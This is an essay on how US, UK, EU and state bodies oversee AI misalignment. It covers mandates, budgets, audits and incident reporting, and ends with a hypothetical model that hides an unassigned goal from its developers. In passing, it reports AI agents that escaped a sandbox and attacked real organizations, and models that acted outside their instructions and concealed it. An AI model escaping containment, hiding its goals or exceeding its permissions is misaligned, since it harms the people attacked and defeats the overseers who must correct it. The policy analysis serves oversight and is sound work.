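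The center had little influence. That summer the government made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The center seems to have tested at least one of them days beforehand, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No official or company is legally required to follow the center's advice.

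Congress has found it hard to check any of this. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Her complaint covers the whole department, so it doesn't show that officials were hiding anything about AI in particular.

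### Money, staff and powers

The Associated Press puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The two accounts imply similar budgets for UK AISI, about $80 million and just under $90 million.

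Showing that a model very rarely misbehaves in a single scenario would cost about half the American center's annual budget, assuming the price of UK AISI's hardest hacking test. The center's director would therefore have good reason to avoid such tests, even if the mandate allowed them.

| Body | Dangers in its mandate | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | "Demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical threats | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan | None; agreements are voluntary |
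| UK AISI | Serious risks to national security and from crime | Roughly $80–90 million a year; over three times the US center's staff | None; agreements are voluntary |
| EU AI Office | Misuse, loss of control and other large-scale risks | More than 125 staff, many of them on other work | Can demand information, evaluate models and seek fines |

#### Britain kept alignment under a security name

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans renamed theirs. In the passage Oduro quotes, the government said the institute would concentrate on "the risks AI poses to national security and crime" and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change resembles the American one, but the British institute's work on alignment grew.

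In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a research fund run by UK AISI with outside partners, awarded its first grants, to 60 projects. Its total funding, some of it from partners, reached £27 million, more than the American center's annual budget. UK AISI also began a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes research on monitoring models' written reasoning. After agents in UK AISI's own tests attacked real organizations in July, the institute said it was examining the incident as both a security and an alignment issue, MLex reported.

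UK AISI also has better connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several flaws that UK AISI found but none that the American center found. This is only weak evidence that the American center found fewer, because it may have kept its findings secret.

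The institute's wide remit didn't make its parts work together, though, since it gave agents internet access in July despite its own findings on cheating. When an organization gives different tasks to different people, as Holmström and Milgrom advise, one group may not act on what another has learned.

#### The EU AI Office can compel

The European Commission created its AI Office in 2024, partly to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Of the three bodies, it has the clearest instruction to consider misalignment. The Act's introductory text lists the dangers that international discussions have identified, including intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further and names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

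- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

European officials can therefore ask about misalignment without first presenting it as a security problem. The Act also gives them powers that the American and British testers lack. From August 2026, the AI Office could demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

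These powers are too new to judge by results. They probably don't apply to an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the July attack, even though the office's mandate explicitly mentions loss of control. The office also has the kind of mixed mission that Carrigan studied, because some of its units promote the European AI industry that others regulate.

### What the wording decided

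The American center's task list stayed nearly the same between June 2025 and November 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's own web page, still has the sentence about demonstrable risks, with "AI" replaced by "SI". Under this mandate, staff asked about misaligned objectives, reached agreements with three more developers and helped to define control incidents, but officials also stopped most of the center's public assessments and the center lost two directors. Since the wording hardly changed, it can't explain why the center's position got so much worse in the spring and summer of 2026.

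The British case also suggests that a mandate's wording matters less than resources and political support. Both governments put security first and dropped bias from their institutes' mandates, but the British institute, which had several times the money, did far more visible work on alignment. This comparison covers only two countries, and they differ in other ways. For example, most leading developers are American, so American officials have more commercial interests to weigh.

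Still, the wording took bias and similar harms off the agenda in both countries, and staff enthusiasm has not brought them back. In the United States, it also favored tests of what models can do over tests of what they tend to do (propensity tests), because the center's main testing task is to evaluate "capabilities that may pose risks to national security". Under the multitask model, even a slight preference of this kind can crowd out propensity tests when the budget is small. Outsiders can't tell how far this has happened, because the center's unpublished evaluations might include tests of what models do unasked.

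A mandate's legal status may matter as much as its content. Lutnick could rewrite the American mandate by announcement, and officials halted publication in June without rewriting it. European officials would need new legislation to remove the AI Office's duties under the Act, but they could still choose not to use its powers.

### Does a security label protect a body or silence it?

People who favor the security label can point to the center's survival. Trump repealed the Biden order behind it within hours of taking office, and his vice president, JD Vance, soon dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". An institute with "safety" in its name was an obvious target, yet its staff continued much the same work under a new name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credits the center's survival to support from both parties, industry groups and the public. That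 support makes it hard to know how much the label contributed.

The label also has practical advantages. Developers hand over unreleased models with the safeguards off, which they might be less willing to do for a body that published everything. Officials with security clearances can compare a model's abilities with what they know about foreign hackers. And politicians who have no interest in alignment may still fund the country's defense against AI agents that break into computers.

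The opposing argument is that calling something a security matter gives security officials a claim to control it and a reason to keep it secret. The events of June 2026 fit this argument well. The executive order was a victory for Cairncross and others who wanted security to count for more in testing, and the halt in publication followed within days. A national security memo from the same period mentions security officials in its section on AI threats but leaves out the center. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that framing decisions this way overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

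The White House also did not disclose what was in its voluntary testing framework, which it finished by its August deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

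UK AISI is the main evidence that a security body can still publish its findings. Its name and mission both refer to security, but it has published results that embarrassed itself and the companies it depends on. The security label alone therefore probably didn't keep the American center from publishing, though it made withholding results easier to justify.

A detailed account of how a model hacked a hardened network could help criminals, so security is a real reason for secrecy, even if it can also be a partisan or bureaucratic excuse. Some Republicans nevertheless want more openness. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish again, suggesting that it do so "to the extent possible" alongside its work for other agencies (Budd, 2026).

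The center could publish a good deal about misalignment while withholding the exploit code. A report that a model acted outside its instructions in 3% of runs, tried to hide it in half of those, and stopped when reminded of its limits would be of little use to an attacker. Other developers could learn from it what to look for in their own models, and customers could learn what they were buying.

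## Adapting existing institutions or building new ones

Governments that want to prepare for misalignment can adapt the reporting laws, testing institutes and customer checks they already have, or build something new. The main argument for adapting is that it is faster, but an adapted institution might do the job badly and still keep a better one from being built.

### The case for adapting

The argument has four premises:

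1. Evidence of misalignment may leave little time to act. OpenAI's experience supports this, since only 64 days separated an agent's failed escape on May 8 from the start of the attack on Hugging Face.
2. Building a new body takes years. California's planned registry of AI auditors supports this, because it may not open until 2029, but the US testing center opened within weeks of the order behind it.
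3. Existing bodies have assets that would help. UK AISI's simulated networks support this, because they showed what agents do unasked, but cloud customer checks would have revealed nothing about agents in a developer's own data center.
4. Officials can change the rules of existing bodies. Federal agencies did so within five months when they stopped requiring harm in their definition of an AI incident, but California had apparently not changed its own definition by November.

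The first premise is plausible, but it relies heavily on one well-documented attack. The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws seem to accept the premise. On September 4 they asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify, because progress in AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not want the pact to replace legislation.

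The second premise holds for legal powers but not for organizations. President Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, with a report due in 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Legal duties take longer, even when an existing agency administers them. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, but developers don't have to hire auditors until 2028. Adapting an existing institution may save little time if the new task needs a new law.

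The fourth premise is most reliable for voluntary rules. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the voluntary testing order of June 2026. Binding rules meet more resistance. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

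### The worry about lock-in

The opposing argument also has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing bodies look for attackers and damage. California's emergency office supports this, since it treated the July attack as a cybersecurity incident below its threshold, but the federal definition of a control incident requires neither an attacker nor damage.
2. Their routines and supporters resist change. UK AISI's decision to keep giving agents internet access supports this, but FEMA's director abolished its national security division in the 1990s.
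3. Their existence lets politicians say that they have dealt with the matter. California's record weakens this, because the state passed two more AI laws while SB 53 was already in force.
4. A later, better design therefore becomes less likely. The definition that three states now share supports this, since changing it in one state would mean separate reporting rules, but Congress created BARDA only two years after the narrower BioShield program.

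The third premise has the least direct evidence. The closest case from 2026 is the White House accord of September 29, in which six technology companies promised to check their own models. Trump called this "self-policing", and Crowell & Moring contrast it with growing calls for regulation. But the Trump administration had already opposed state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so Trump would probably have resisted regulation even without the accord.

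Federal AI policy has also changed too often to look locked in. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and 17 months later he ordered a voluntary form of pre-release review, which PPC Land describes as coming full circle. An arrangement created by executive order is easy to adapt, but the next president can revoke it just as easily.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. It proposes that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. It also predicts that California's first decisions, such as how much detail to require in safety frameworks, will affect the state's approach for years. That forecast is reasonable, but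 the law has not been in force long enough to test it.

### When adapting is worth the risk

Both arguments can be right, because adapting existing institutions helps in the next few years and the harm from lock-in comes later. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between adapting and building depends on.

Suppose misalignment would cause 10 units of harm a year. A purpose-built body would prevent 6 of them but take three years to set up, so it would work for seven of the next ten years. If the government adapts nothing, the chance that it builds this body is 50%. The expected harm prevented over ten years is

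50% × 7 × 6 = 21 units

Now suppose the government adapts its existing institutions, and they prevent 2 units a year until the new body replaces them. They would prevent 20 units over the decade if the government never built the new body. If it did, the total would be 3 × 2 + 7 × 6 = 48. With a probability *p* that the government still builds it, the expected total is

20 + 28*p*

This is more than 21 whenever *p* is above about 4%. Adapting would be the better choice even if it almost ruled out the purpose-built body.

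If the adapted institutions prevent only half a unit a year, the expected total is 5 + 38.5*p*, which exceeds 21 only when *p* is above about 42%. Adapting would then be a mistake if it lowered the chance of building the new body from 50% to 40%.

So the strength of lock-in matters less than how well the adapted institution works. The most dangerous case is a weak adaptation that prevents little harm but lets politicians claim credit. The calculation leaves out learning. Including it could favor adapting, because officials who have run an imperfect reporting system know more about designing the next one.

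### Features that keep an institution adaptable

Arnold and Llerena recommend several features that would let officials change course without waiting for new legislation.

One proposal would give agencies limited power to write rules, including rules about which events developers must report. Officials could then stop requiring reports of an event once they understand it well. Illinois doesn't go that far. From January 2029, its emergency agency must report every year and may recommend changes to the law, but only the legislature can make them.

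Rulemaking power could also let a hostile administration narrow the definitions. Legislators could guard against this by writing a minimum list into the law and allowing officials only to add to it. International health rules include such a list, under which countries must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would extend the idea to AI when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects.

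Officials also need to know about models that companies have not released. Arnold and Llerena favor regular reports on these models over reports tied to a launch. They cite METR's argument that periodic reporting removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before release.

Investigative powers matter because officials often can't know what to ask until after an incident. After the July attack, outside experts wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the agents, and how much effort it took to stop them. A developer could file a complete incident report under SB 53 without answering any of these questions.

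Information also has to reach people who can use it. State limits on sharing internal-use assessments make that harder, and Arnold and Llerena oppose them. The EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the most sensitive details, such as working exploits, may need tighter limits than a description of how a model behaved.

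Scheduled reviews make officials examine their rules even when nothing has gone wrong. California's yearly review would be more useful if it also had to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

#### Authority to respond

None of these features stops a model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for catastrophic cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly.

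He separates accidental loss of control from adversarial cases, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, he recommends "circuit breakers", automatic cut-offs set up in advance, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, officials would work through increasingly drastic measures that need prior authorization, from closer monitoring and isolation up to shutting down networks or even power supplies. They would have to eliminate the threat before lifting the restrictions, because a contained system could otherwise start again.

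Gruetzemacher thinks governments could introduce circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. But his distinction between accidents and adversaries would be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, as Hugging Face found when it could not tell at first what had attacked it. The first step should probably be the same in both cases, with investigators working out the cause afterwards. Deciding in advance who can stop a system would also help in smaller incidents like those of 2026, which were far milder than his scenarios.

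### Audits and outside evaluators added in 2026

#### Illinois's audit duty

In a case of layering, Illinois added an annual audit to a disclosure law modeled on California's. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor to check whether they have complied with the law, including by following their own published safety frameworks. A developer that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, Levi and colleagues report.

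The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict the auditor's notes.

The audit covers misalignment indirectly. As in California, a developer's framework must address models that get around oversight, so an auditor can check whether the developer did what it promised. The Senate's text doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones. Under the same text, the state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report and has no explicit right to demand the full version.

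Other governments may copy the idea. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would have the federal government license the auditors, and a Virginia law that orders a study of a similar scheme.

#### California's auditor registry

California is building a new institution inside an existing agency. On September 9, Governor Newsom signed one law creating a registry of AI auditors and another on how independent organizations can assess AI systems, according to CIO Dive. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

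The registry does little about misalignment by itself, because it regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them, and neither does SB 53. If California did require audits, the registry's disclosure rule would be useful. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must list what they could not assess and any gaps in their access, so an auditor who could not read a model's reasoning would have to report that.

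An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's standards. This makes sense for independence, which accountants have long had rules about. But an accounting license doesn't show that someone can judge why a model misbehaved, and regulators who rely on accountants could repeat the nuclear planners' mistake of hiring experts in what they already knew how to measure.

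#### The accord and embedded evaluators

The White House accord adds an internal oversight team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to the companies' own controls. It addresses misalignment more directly than either state measure. Companies are supposed to monitor their models' alignment during training and after release, and to keep the models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. But the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

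The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Four weeks is little time to choose auditors for such unfamiliar work, so the companies may turn to firms they already use. The accord is voluntary and the auditors will report to the companies' boards, so officials may learn only what the companies choose to tell them.

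In September, Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In this case, private companies are building a new institution. Evaluators who work inside a company could detect misalignment better than any of the other measures, because they could examine unreleased models and read transcripts as they appear, whereas METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack. The value of embedded evaluators will depend on whether they can publish without the company's permission and whether the company can remove them when they find something embarrassing.

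### A hidden goal in an unreleased model

Suppose a large developer in California is testing an unreleased model. Its researchers find strong signs in the model's written reasoning and internal workings that it is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. When they ask about the goal, the model conceals it. They repeat the tests and get the same result. The model has harmed nobody and has not tried to leave the company's systems.

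The developer has signed the White House accord and the EU's Code of Practice, and it has voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes. The table shows who would have a role and which steps are missing.

| | Who must hear about it | Who may examine the model | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cal OES, in a periodic summary, if the developer has assessed the risk | **Missing:** no state body has a clear power to test it | **Missing:** no agency; a court might, in a lawsuit |
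| US federal government | **Missing:** reports are voluntary | CAISSI, if the developer agrees | **Missing:** no clear power over internal use |
| UK | **Missing:** UK AISI can't require a report | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | **Missing:** UK AISI has no such power |
| EU | **Probably missing** before release | **Probably missing** before release; the AI Office afterwards | **Missing** before release; the AI Office afterwards |

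In California, the developer could probably avoid filing an incident report, either because its researchers were testing for deception or because nobody could show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The finding should appear in the next summary of internal risks, but that could be three months away.

An employee responsible for such risks could tell the attorney general sooner. Wilson Sonsini notes that California also lets these employees sue if the company retaliates. The attorney general could then ask a court to act, as California did after the July attack, but a judge might hesitate if nobody has suffered harm.

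Federal agencies want reports of control incidents and near misses, but it is unclear whether a model concealing a goal counts as either. The developer's board committee and outside auditor might find out about the concealment through the accord, and the board could stop the work. The restriction on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models suggests that officials can sometimes limit who uses a model, but not that they could make a company stop training a model or using it internally.

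UK AISI has the most relevant experience because it has already tested whether models sabotage safety research, but it would still need an invitation. British ministers may have general emergency powers, though they would struggle to justify using them against a model that had misbehaved only in a test.

The EU has the strongest powers, but they probably apply too late. The AI Office could examine or restrict the model once it was on sale in Europe, but by then the developer might have used it for months, perhaps to help train its successor. If the company already sold a closely related model in Europe, officials could ask about that model and might learn of the problem indirectly.

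Governments could fill some of these gaps without a new agency. California could require developers to report strong evidence that a model conceals its goals, promptly and confidentially, and let Cal OES pass the reports to CAISI. CAISI could then examine the model under its existing agreement, though the developer could still refuse. Giving CAISI a right to examine the model would require legislation.

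The power to order a halt would also need legislation, and it would face the strongest objections. Tests for hidden goals are immature, so a false alarm could delay a developer's work by weeks, and a company that fears a halt has a reason not to look for hidden goals. A short pause on expanding a model's internal use, with a fixed deadline for an independent examination, would limit the delay from a false alarm. Waiving penalties for developers that report promptly would make them less reluctant to look, but a developer might still fear the delay more than a fine.
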